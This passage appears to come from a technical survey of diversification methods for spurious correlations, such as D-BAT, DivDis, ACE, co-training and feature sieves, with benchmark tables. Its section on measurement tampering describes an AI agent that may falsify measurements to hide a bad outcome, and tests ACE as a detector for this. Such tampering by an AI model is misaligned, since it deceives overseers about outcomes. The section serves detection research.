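L is the ERM loss on the labeled data. The other two terms use only unlabeled target data, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other:

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Here it compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent.

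Suppose two heads are always confident, and each assigns half of the unlabeled images to class 0 and half to class 1. If their predictions are independent, all four pairs of classes occur with probability ¼ and the mutual information is 0. If the heads always agree, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur with probability ½ instead of ¼, so the mutual information is 2 × ½ × log(½ ÷ ¼) = log 2, or about 0.69. It is also log 2 if they always disagree, because one head's prediction still determines the other's.

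Lee and colleagues chose independence rather than disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every target input even though both use the same features.

The mutual information has a loophole of its own. A head that assigns every unlabeled image to class 1 is independent of every other head, because its answer never varies. The third term closes this loophole:

R(fᵢ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

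This term compares how often a head predicts each class with the proportions p(y) that the user expects, such as those of the training labels. If p(y) is split evenly between two classes, a head that always predicts class 1 receives a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), the same as for full agreement. Lee and colleagues treat the term as optional. With complete correlation, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 77.5% to 82.4% but slightly lowered accuracy by the same measure on two CelebA tasks.

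On a toy problem with two features, both heads first learned nearly the same function as ERM. Once they fitted the training data, the mutual information began to fall and the heads diverged, each relying on a different feature. Lee and colleagues normally use 16 labeled target examples to choose a head.

### Opposition and independence favor different models

If the unlabeled MNIST-CIFAR images pair digits and vehicles at random, a digit classifier and a vehicle classifier agree on about half of them. Their predictions are independent, so DivDis's mutual information term favors this pair. D-BAT's agreement term would be lower if the classifiers also disagreed on the matching half, and only the labeled examples prevent h₂ from doing this.

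If every unlabeled image shows a mismatch, the same two classifiers give opposite answers on all of them, which minimizes D-BAT's term but maximizes DivDis's mutual information.

Pagliardini and colleagues used a case like this to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. Their training points lie in two opposite quadrants of a plane, so a horizontal, vertical or diagonal boundary can separate the classes. The unlabeled points lie in the other two quadrants. With h₁ fixed as the horizontal boundary, maximizing disagreement selected the vertical boundary as h₂, which uses the other coordinate. Minimizing mutual information instead selected the diagonal boundary, which splits each of the unlabeled quadrants in half and uses both coordinates.

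The calculation is right, but the result depends on where the unlabeled points lie. In the toy problem on which Lee and colleagues trained DivDis, the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants. The horizontal and vertical boundaries are independent on these points and agree on half of them, while the horizontal and diagonal boundaries agree on three quarters. Minimizing mutual information therefore favors the vertical boundary too.

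D-BAT's term is a sum over single inputs, so it works with small batches. Mutual information has to be estimated from many inputs at once, and the estimate from a batch of one is always zero.

### Benchmarks with every counterexample removed

To test DivDis under complete correlation, Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training sets of three standard benchmarks and added "CC" to the benchmarks' names. The Waterbirds-CC training set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The unlabeled data is the original validation set, in which bird type and background are independent.

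CelebA-CC uses new pairs of attributes instead of blond hair and gender. In CelebA-CC-1, the label is whether the person's mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick. In CelebA-CC-2, the label is attractiveness and the spurious feature is smiling. MultiNLI-CC keeps negation words as the spurious feature, but a yes-or-no feature cannot determine three labels, so the correlation there is looser than the name suggests.

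The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of DivDis, ERM and two methods designed for incomplete correlation, JTT and Group DRO. JTT upweights the examples that a first model gets wrong, and Group DRO minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest.

| Dataset | Random guessing | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
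| CelebA-CC-1 | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC-2 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

On ordinary Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues had measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for ERM. The two experiments differ in their details, but the drop to 7.0% suggests that ERM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the 240 minority images.

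The comparison favors DivDis, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because the other three methods received no unlabeled target data. In a fairer check, they also used target labels to choose the better model from an ordinary two-member ensemble. The chosen model reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds-CC, so this selection step alone explains little of DivDis's result. They also report that DivDis with 4 labeled target examples outperformed two methods trained on 128, including one that retrained only the last layer.

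CelebA-CC-3, where the label is wavy hair and the spurious feature is high cheekbones, is an exception. Worst-group accuracy was 71.9% for ERM and 83.7% for Group DRO, but only 67.1% for DivDis. Wavy hair is probably easier for a network to detect than high cheekbones, in which case simplicity bias already favored the core feature. D-BAT offers some protection because its first model is always an ordinary ERM network, which the user can fall back on.

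Results were mixed on the unmodified benchmarks, where the correlation is incomplete. When Lee and colleagues tuned the settings for worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on Waterbirds and JTT had 86.7%. When they tuned for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 81.0% for DivDis and 62.5% for JTT. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% with either tuning, while JTT scored 81.1% when tuned for worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

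On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% with unlabeled images from the validation hospital. D-BAT had reached 88.8% with the same kind of data, and the best of five other methods that use unlabeled images reached 86.7%.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays, where a spurious feature occurs naturally. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. DivDis raised AUC slightly among patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737, while AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.902 among patients with one. Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabeled set to contain equal numbers of images with and without drains, which is only possible if someone has recorded which images show drains.

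### Fewer models than the gradient penalty needs

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with a gradient penalty on Teney and colleagues' collages, which contain four predictive blocks. When 16 gradient-penalized classifiers shared all layers except the last, they stayed near chance on every block but the MNIST digit. DivDis, which shares these layers by design, reached 75.1% accuracy on the house numbers, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the vehicles with only four heads. A shared extractor can satisfy the gradient penalty by outputting the digit twice, but this does not satisfy DivDis, because two heads that read different copies of the digit still give the same answers.

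Sixteen gradient-penalized networks without shared layers scored 72.1%, 64.6% and 58.4% on the same three blocks. DivDis, with a quarter as many models, was slightly better on two blocks and worse on the vehicles. In Lee and colleagues' own version with images twice as wide and high, the gradient-penalized networks no longer learned anything beyond the digit, while DivDis performed about as well as before. The number of heads still has to suit the data, since two did worse than four.

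DivDis had an important advantage in this comparison because it used unlabeled collages with the four blocks mixed at random, which the gradient penalty never used. It had the same advantage on Waterbirds-CC, where two models trained with the gradient penalty scored 33.4%, no better than the 34.8% of an ordinary ensemble. Teney and colleagues had also used dozens of models instead of two.

### Co-training models that differ from the start

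Unlabeled data without the spurious correlation can also help when it is used to make models agree rather than disagree. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) starts with two models that cannot easily use the same features. One receives images that an edge detector has reduced to outlines, so it depends mainly on shape. The other processes images only in small patches (20 by 20 pixels of a 96 by 96 image), so it depends mainly on texture and color.

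Both models first train on the labeled images and then exchange predicted labels for the unlabeled ones, a process called co-training. For each class, the models take turns adding their most confident predictions to a common pool, which can contain conflicting labels for the same image. Both models then continue training on the labeled images and the pool. The pool grows by 5% of the unlabeled images per round and includes them all after 20 rounds. Finally, a standard network trains from scratch on the result.

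One test used STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with each class tinted a different color in the labeled images only. Another used CelebA with gender as the label and hair color as the spurious feature, the reverse of their usual roles. The labeled images showed 500 blond women and 500 men who were not blond, while the unlabeled images contained all four combinations of gender and hair color in equal numbers. The table gives average test accuracy in percent and includes self-training, in which a model learns only from its own predicted labels.

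| Dataset and model | Labeled data only | Self-training | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted STL-10, texture model | 13.1 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| Tinted STL-10, shape model | 56.0 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| CelebA, texture model | 69.4 | 64.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, shape model | 80.9 | 85.7 | 89.6 |

The texture model cannot reduce its reliance on color by training on its own predicted labels, because those labels reflect the same reliance. The shape model hardly detects color, so its labels for the unlabeled images don't follow the tint or the hair. The texture model therefore has to learn other features to match them.

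On tinted STL-10, however, the shape model helped the texture model but got almost no help in return. A standard network reached 57.9% accuracy when trained on the co-trained models' labels and 57.8% when trained on the self-trained shape model's labels. The texture model did contribute on CelebA, where the corresponding figures were 92.0% and 86.6%.

Co-training doesn't need labeled target data to choose between models, but it requires a good guess about what the spurious feature is. Jain and colleagues could use an edge detector because both of their spurious features were colors. If the spurious feature were a chest drain in an X-ray, a shape model would probably learn it, because a drain also has edges. Jain and colleagues also assume that the spurious correlation is absent from the unlabeled data.

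### Disagreement losses since 2022

*DIVE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Each model selects part of the graph and predicts the label from only that part. The loss penalizes overlap between the selected parts, measured as the number of edges that both of two models select divided by the number that at least one selects. This requires no unlabeled data, since the models already select different parts of the training graphs.

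In one synthetic test, each graph joined a base, such as a ladder or a wheel, to a small motif that determined the label. Test accuracy rose from 63.8% with ERM to 85.8% with three models trained this way. Without the overlap penalty, it was 70.1%. Sun and colleagues report that their method scored best in 13 of 15 settings, though in each setting they count the best of three collection sizes. They choose the final model by its accuracy on labeled out-of-distribution validation data.

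Gradient descent cannot work directly on a count of disagreements because the count changes in jumps, so training methods minimize a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some substitutes in use are not Bayes consistent: even with unlimited data, minimizing them may not maximize disagreement. It proposes a replacement and lists D-BAT as a method that trains models through disagreement.

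Disagreement can also be used to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures from another dataset. Ordinary ensembles often assigned their answers a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7 and lost less than one point of ordinary accuracy. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) has the same goal for remote-sensing images. The method blurs about 30% of the images in each batch and trains several heads to classify the clean images correctly but disagree on the blurred ones, so it needs no separate unlabeled dataset.

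## When disagreement finds the core feature, and how a model is chosen

D-BAT and DivDis both train models that fit the labeled data and differ on unlabeled inputs, but D-BAT rewards opposite answers and DivDis rewards independent ones. The same unlabeled images can therefore suit one method and mislead the other. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how much this matters. They describe a dataset by its spurious ratio. If h* is the true labeling rule and h is a rule that uses only the spurious feature, the ratio is

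r = share of inputs x for which h(x) = h*(x)

A ratio of 1 means that the spurious feature always points to the correct class, and a ratio of 0 means that it always points to the wrong one. With two equally common classes, a ratio of 0.5 means that the feature gives no information about the label. The MNIST-CIFAR training images have a ratio of 1, and a set that pairs digits and vehicles at random has a ratio of 0.5.

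### Why each loss has its own best ratio

Benoit and colleagues start with points in a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The true rule assigns class 1 when x₁ is positive, and the spurious rule assigns class 1 when x₂ is negative. All the training points come from the two quadrants where the rules agree.

| Quadrant | True class | Class by the spurious rule | Training points |
|---|---|---|---|
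| Top left | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | No |

Each model can use only a straight boundary through the center, and the first model, h₁, is fixed as the spurious rule. DivDis normally trains its heads together, so for a fair comparison Benoit and colleagues wrote a sequential version that also trains h₂ against a fixed h₁.

At a ratio of 0, all unlabeled points lie in the top right and bottom left, the case Pagliardini and colleagues had used to argue against mutual information. D-BAT recovers the true rule, which contradicts h₁ on all of these points, while DivDis returns a diagonal boundary, which agrees with h₁ on half of them.

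At 0.5, the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants evenly, so the true rule agrees with h₁ on half of them and DivDis recovers it. D-BAT's agreement term still rewards every contradiction, including in the top left and bottom right, where the training labels require the models to agree. D-BAT returns the inverse of the spurious rule, which assigns class 1 wherever x₂ is positive. This rule contradicts h₁ everywhere and misclassifies every training point.

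The proof of this last result assumes that both models assign every class a probability of 0 or 1. A single agreement then makes the disagreement loss infinite (−log 0), so Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT chooses the inverted rule for any weight α. That step is doubtful, because under the same assumption the usual classification loss is also infinite for a misclassified training point.

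With less extreme probabilities, the outcome depends on α. Suppose both models always give their preferred class a probability of 0.9. The true rule then has an average training loss of 0.11 and an average agreement term of 0.96, while the inverted rule has averages of 2.30 and 0.20. The inverted rule therefore has the lower total once α exceeds about 2.9. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that α must be large enough in practice, and their trained linear classifiers did learn the inverted rule.

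At ratios between these two, both methods return intermediate solutions. At a ratio of 0.25, a quarter of the unlabeled points lie in the training quadrants, where the models have to agree. To reach agreement on half of all points, DivDis must also agree with h₁ on a third of the remaining points, and it is wrong on all of that third. In the experiments, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually from the true rule toward the inverted one as the ratio rose. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network gave the same pattern.

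### The same test on images

Benoit and colleagues then trained small convolutional networks on MNIST-CIFAR and varied how often the unlabeled images paired a zero with a car. They measured accuracy on balanced test images. As in all their other experiments, they reported the best of the trained models, so their figures are upper limits for a user who has to choose a model without test labels.

D-BAT performed best at a ratio of 0, and DivDis at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when a method was used away from its best ratio. Above 0.5, the accuracy of both methods declined toward chance, as it must when the unlabeled images become more like the training images. Neither choosing the best α for each ratio nor training more models changed this pattern.

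D-BAT can still help when the ratio is 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues used unlabeled MNIST/CIFAR-10 images whose digits were random, which gives that ratio, and D-BAT beat ERM by 23 points.

The effect was also much smaller on photographs. Benoit and colleagues built a version of CelebA in which hair color, the label, is completely correlated with gender, the spurious feature. The table gives average test accuracy in percent for three spurious ratios of the unlabeled data.

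| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, sequential | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method is again best at its predicted ratio, but moving the ratio from 0 to 0.5 changes accuracy by only one or two points. Whether the unlabeled set contains any counterexamples matters far more, changing accuracy by 8 to 13 points. The 30-point drop shows that a large loss is possible, but it isn't an estimate of the typical loss.

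### Disagreement is not enough without a suitable network

Even with ideal unlabeled data, models can disagree in ways unrelated to the core feature. Suppose four unlabeled images all show waterbirds. One model labels them waterbird, waterbird, landbird, landbird. Another alternates between the two classes, and a third labels only the first and last as waterbirds. Any two of these models agree on exactly two images, so they are maximally diverse by DivDis's measure, but each is right only half the time. Adding the opposites of all three and a model that always answers "landbird" gives seven models, none better than chance.

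Benoit and colleagues prove that such sets exist in general. For two classes and N new inputs, there can be 2N − 1 models that all fit the training data, but any two agree on at most half of the new inputs and none is more than 50% accurate on them. They construct these sets from Hadamard codes, families of binary strings in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions.

D-BAT and DivDis usually avoid such arbitrary labelings because a network learns some rules more easily than others. The models they produce therefore depend on the network's architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues compared several combinations of the two on Waterbirds-CC, where background and bird type are completely correlated, and on Office-Home. The second-best network scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard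 benchmark for image classifiers, was a poor guide to which network to use, since the network that scored highest there did clearly worse than the best choice in every case.

Training more models did not close the gap. With the second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC of 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. It got worse when the number of heads rose as far as 64. D-BAT, which trains its models one after another, stayed at 57.1% from two models to five, so no later model beat the better of the first two. Two models may be enough on Waterbirds-CC, though, because it has only one prominent spurious feature. On the collages with four predictive blocks, four heads had beaten two.

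The best network can also change with the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, using a split of the ten classes into two sets of five as the true labels. They took two spurious labelings from earlier work, one that a fully connected network learns easily and one that suits a ResNet18. The training set contained only images on which the true labels and both spurious labelings agreed. One unlabeled set had a spurious ratio of 0 for the labeling that suits the fully connected network and 0.5 for the other. A second unlabeled set reversed these ratios.

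With the first unlabeled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using the fully connected network and 56.7% using the ResNet18. With the second, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet18 rose to 77.0%. The architecture determines which spurious labeling h₁ learns, and D-BAT needs the ratio for that labeling to be near 0. The relevant ratio therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data. A user cannot calculate it without target labels, and may not know which spurious feature to calculate it for.

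### Telling training data from unlabeled data

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge a shortcut in which h₂ learns to tell unlabeled images from training images. This can occur at any ratio. If the unlabeled images are slightly blurrier, h₂ can copy h₁'s answer on sharp images and reverse it on blurry ones. The only new thing h₂ has learned is to detect blur, and if h₁ is right on half of the blurry test images, h₂ is also right on half.

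This may be one reason D-BAT gained less on MNIST/CIFAR-10 when the unlabeled images showed different classes from the training images, but Pagliardini and colleagues did not test this.

DivDis has a similar weakness. One head could copy the other on sharp images but classify blurry ones by any irrelevant property that divides them evenly, such as brightness. The two heads would then be independent on the unlabeled data. Ideally, the unlabeled inputs would differ from the training inputs only in how the features are combined. This is easy to arrange in a synthetic dataset but hard with images from another hospital.

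### ACE: disagreement on part of the unlabeled data

Both losses build in an assumption about how often two features conflict. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) let the user adjust this assumption. Their method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), rewards confident disagreement on only a chosen share of the unlabeled inputs and leaves the models free to agree on the rest.

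The true share of conflicting inputs is called the mix rate. For two features it is one minus the spurious ratio. The user supplies a lower bound on it, b. With two classes, two heads can disagree in two ways: head 1 predicts 0 and head 2 predicts 1, or the reverse. For each batch of N unlabeled inputs, ACE ranks the inputs by p₁(0) · p₂(1), the probability of the first combination, and puts the top k into a set T₀₁. It fills a set T₁₀ in the same way for the reverse combination. By default k is bN/2, rounded down. Training then minimizes the ERM loss of both heads plus a weighted copy of

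(1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(0) − log p₂(1) ] over T₀₁ + (1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(1) − log p₂(0) ] over T₁₀

This is the usual classification loss, with the disagreement as the label. In a batch of 64 images with b = 0.1, each set contains 3 images, so the other 58 have no influence. With b = 0.5, each set contains 16. The heads start from different random weights, so they disagree slightly on some images. The loss strengthens the disagreement where it is already largest, and the new predictions determine the sets for the next batch. During training, b rises from zero to its final value, so the earliest updates use only the clearest cases.

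When the classes are imbalanced, one kind of disagreement may be much rarer than the other. For such datasets, ACE fills a single set with the strongest disagreements of either kind.

If the bound holds for both kinds of conflict, a perfect digit classifier and a perfect vehicle classifier have zero loss, because the top k images in each set are all real mismatches. The same pair minimizes D-BAT's term only if every unlabeled image is a mismatch, and minimizes DivDis's mutual information only if the two features are independent. Independent features can have a spurious ratio other than 0.5. If each feature is positive in 10% of inputs, independent features conflict on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them, so DivDis's best spurious ratio is 0.82. Daniels and colleagues note that the right answer must have the lowest loss, but that this is not sufficient, since ERM also meets this condition without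 producing any diversity.

ACE also discourages compromises such as the diagonal boundary. It trains toward definite answers, which pushes boundaries into the gaps between dense clusters of inputs. That helps if real features separate the data into clusters, as Daniels and colleagues assume.

### How ACE performs when the bound is right or wrong

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 on six datasets with complete correlation: a grid of two-dimensional points, MNIST paired with Fashion-MNIST, MNIST paired with CIFAR-10, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They varied the true mix rate from 0.1 to 1. They scored one head on the core feature and the other on the spurious one, averaged the two accuracies, and measured the gain over ERM.

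At a mix rate of 0.1, ACE with the 0.1 bound did best, but its accuracy declined as conflicts became more common and the bound became too loose. With the 0.5 bound, ACE did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above. It did poorly below that because the loss forces the heads to disagree on images whose features agree. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. These mix rates correspond to spurious ratios of 0.5 and 0, so the experiment confirms Benoit and colleagues' finding on a wider set of data, including text.

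D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other, so the first model uses a mix of both and h₂ has no single feature to oppose. Each of D-BAT's models also trained for half as many epochs.

Daniels and colleagues obtained the following accuracies, in percent, on ordinary Waterbirds, which has 240 counterexamples in its training set. The last column gives the worst-group accuracy for bird type and its standard deviation.

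| Method | Bird type, average | Background, average | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with the 0.5 bound separates the two features best, as its background accuracy shows. Its lead over DivDis in the worst group is smaller than DivDis's standard deviation, so it is only weak evidence that ACE is better there. D-BAT and DivDis both did much worse here than in their original papers, where D-BAT averaged 88.7% and DivDis reached 81.0% in the worst group even when tuned only for average accuracy. Part of the difference probably comes from tuning, because Daniels and colleagues used no target labels to choose hyperparameters. When they trained D-BAT's first model on background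 labels instead of bird labels, average accuracy on bird type rose to 89.6%, probably because the second model then had a cleaner background classifier to disagree with.

ACE can be tuned without target labels because its total loss on held-out labeled and unlabeled data tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. The same approach worked well for D-BAT and DivDis only near their preferred mix rates. Lee and colleagues reported that the loss on held-out labeled training data was enough to tune DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds, but Daniels and colleagues found almost no relation between that loss and accuracy under complete correlation.

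The bound is harder to set. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that does not raise the validation loss much, since the loss should climb once the bound exceeds the true mix rate. The loss gave a very strong signal on the synthetic images and a moderate one on photographs. However, they call their cutoff ad hoc, and they chose it knowing the true mix rate and test accuracy. The procedure also takes many training runs. The other limitation they state is that the heads may still disagree because of unrelated features, which ACE does nothing to prevent.

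### A test on measurement tampering

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering detection. In this task, an AI agent acts and several measurements indicate whether the outcome is good. On trusted data the measurements are always accurate, so "all measurements are positive" and "the outcome is good" are completely correlated. The two can differ on untrusted data, because the agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. A detector must separate real successes from fake ones, which make up about 10% of the untrusted cases.

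The agent never tampers when the outcome really is good, so the heads can disagree in only one way. ACE's loss used only that combination, with a bound of 0.1. The detector can therefore be identified without target labels, because it must be the head that predicts "bad" when the two disagree.

The tests used language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on two benchmarks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. The best existing method trains on cases where the measurements contradict one another, which is a sign of failed tampering. Its AUC was 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that method on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE scored lower than that method but clearly beat two simpler baselines and DivDis.

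ACE did this without seeing the individual measurements on the untrusted data, so it might still work against an agent that leaves no such traces. But the untrusted cases are also generally harder than the trusted ones, so the heads can disagree in other ways.

### Choosing a model with a few labels

In most tasks, nothing indicates in advance which head uses the core feature. Suppose one head classifies cows and camels by the animal and another by the ground. A label for a cow on grass doesn't help, because both heads predict "cow". For a cow in the desert, the animal head predicts "cow" and the ground head predicts "camel", so one label identifies the right head.

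Lee and colleagues find such images by active querying. They score each unlabeled input by how far the heads' predictions differ, summed over all pairs of heads, and request labels for the highest-scoring inputs. They then select the head with the highest accuracy on these labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to make this selection.

Labeling random inputs is simpler, and annotators can do it before training, but some labels will fall on inputs where the heads agree, which don't help choose between them. If the heads agree on a share s of the inputs, the probability that all m random labels are uninformative is sᵐ. With four labels, this is about 6% for s = 0.5 and 66% for s = 0.9. With 16 labels and s = 0.9, it is still 19%. Active querying is therefore worth the extra effort when the mix rate is low.

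Even the better of two heads can be wrong on some of the inputs where they disagree. If it is right on 80% of those inputs, choosing between the heads using one randomly drawn label results in the wrong choice 20% of the time. Using the majority over five labels reduces this to about 6%. This may be why Lee and colleagues normally request 16 labels, even though one can suffice.

In tests on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two methods with 128. One method added minority examples to the training set and ran ERM. The other trained a network by ERM and then fine-tuned its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis used labels more efficiently than both even when the inputs to label were chosen at random.

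DivDis needed only 4 labels rather than 128 because it used them to choose between two finished classifiers, which takes far fewer labels than fitting even one layer. It had also already learned from unlabeled target images, which the other two methods never saw. Those methods needed to know which examples belonged to minority groups, while active querying needs only ordinary labels. But more labels won't help if neither head has learned the core feature.

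Heat maps can sometimes replace target labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On one MNIST-CIFAR training image, both heads gave the same answer, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. To choose between the heads, a person needs only this image and the knowledge that the vehicle matters. The approach works only when the features occupy different parts of the image. In Colored-MNIST, a digit's color and shape share the same pixels, so the two maps could look alike.

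## Suppressing the features a network learns first

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE leave the simple feature in place and use unlabeled data to make another model differ from the one that relies on it. Other methods remove or weaken the simple feature and then train on what is left. These methods don't require group labels or unlabeled target data during training, but they assume that the features a network learns first are the ones it shouldn't rely on.

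### Erasing features in the early layers

Simple features take little computation, so they tend to appear in a network's early layers and spread to later ones. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer to find these features, and alternates between two training steps.

In the first step, the main network trains as in ERM while the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer's output. The auxiliary network's gradients do not flow back into the main network, so it can only use features that layer already encodes. On MNIST-CIFAR, it will learn to predict the label from the digit.

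The second step takes place once every few batches. The auxiliary network stays fixed, and only the layers below it change, in the direction that lowers the forgetting loss

−(1/n) Σ_c log q_c

Here n is the number of classes and q_c is the probability that the auxiliary network assigns to class c. With two classes, the loss is 1.20 when the auxiliary network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both are 0.5. The early layers thus learn to produce an output from which the auxiliary network cannot predict the label, and the later layers have to use other features.

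How much the sieve erases depends on the auxiliary network's position and depth, how often the second step runs, and the weight given to the forgetting loss. Tiwari and Shenoy choose these settings by validation accuracy instead of always erasing simple features because, they note, a simple feature may be the best one.

### Accuracy when the erased feature is the core one

Tiwari and Shenoy tested how much that tuning matters on two synthetic datasets, a two-class Colored-MNIST (red zeros and green ones) and MNIST-CIFAR. In the training images, the simple feature (color or digit) and the complex one (shape or vehicle) both predict the label perfectly. They tuned the sieve twice on each dataset, once with validation images in which only the complex feature still predicted the label and once with images in which only the simple one did. The table gives accuracy in percent on test images with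 a single informative feature.

| Training | Only color informative | Only shape informative | Only digit informative | Only vehicle informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, tuned for the complex feature | 92.2 | 57.0 | 100 | 58.1 |
| Sieve, tuned for the complex feature | 58.1 | 99.5 | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| Sieve, tuned for the simple feature | 99.6 | 52.4 | 99.8 | 47.2 |

Removing the simple feature doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the complex one. On Colored-MNIST, the sieve made the network switch almost completely from color to shape. On MNIST-CIFAR, it erased the digit just as thoroughly, but accuracy on the vehicles rose by only 4 points, less than the sieve's standard deviation of 4.6. Shah and colleagues had trained a network that reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone, so the network with the sieve left most of the available information unused.

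The same row shows that the sieve can erase a core feature. If the digit is what matters after deployment, the sieve has lowered accuracy from 100% to chance. The last row avoids this only because someone knew which feature to randomize in the validation images to break the correlation.

On natural images, Tiwari and Shenoy report the following accuracies, in percent. NICO shows animals in various settings, some of which are missing from the training set. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ordinary ImageNet models misclassify, and the networks tested on it had trained on nine broad ImageNet classes. The CelebA figures cover only the images that break the correlation between hair color and gender.

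| Dataset | ERM | Best competing method | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on images like the test set | 51.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| BAR, tuned on images like the training set | 35.3 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 52.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| NICO, animals | 75.9 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 36.0 | 40.0 |

The second BAR row is the most useful because neither the training nor the validation images contained a counterexample. The sieve still did well there, though its lead over the best competitor, Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty, is smaller than its standard deviation. Its lead over ERM's 35.3% is harder to interpret. Teney and colleagues measured 62.0% on BAR for an ordinary classifier on pretrained ResNet features, and the sieve also starts from pretrained weights, so much of that lead may have little to do with erasing.

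### Removing a direction from the input

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) presents OrthoP, a method that leaves the first model unchanged and alters the training data for a second. OrthoP takes the main directions of the first model's first-layer weights, which are the input directions the model responds to most strongly, and removes them from every training input. It then trains the second model on the altered inputs and averages the two models' outputs.

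Deleting a direction is a projection. If v is a vector of length 1, the projection of an input x is

x − (v · x) v

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the first model classifies by the sign of 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so that v = (0.6, 0.8). Consider a training set with three kinds of input:

| Input | Label | Score v · x | Input after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Positive | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
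| (0.4, 2.2) | Positive | 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−1.2, −1.6) | Negative | −2 | (0, 0) |

After the projection, all three points lie on one line, with the negative examples in the middle and the positive ones on either side. This is the 3-slab pattern from Shah and colleagues' experiments. A network trained on the original inputs would not use it, because a single threshold along v is enough to separate the classes, but the second model has no other feature to use. The two models therefore give different predictions when the features conflict. For example, the first model classifies the input (1.2, 1.6) as positive because its score is 2, while the second classifies it as negative because it projects to (0, 0).

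Morwani and colleagues prove that this works for a broad family of datasets in which the coordinates are independent given the label and only one coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, and under some technical conditions, the first model uses only that coordinate and the second uses only the others.

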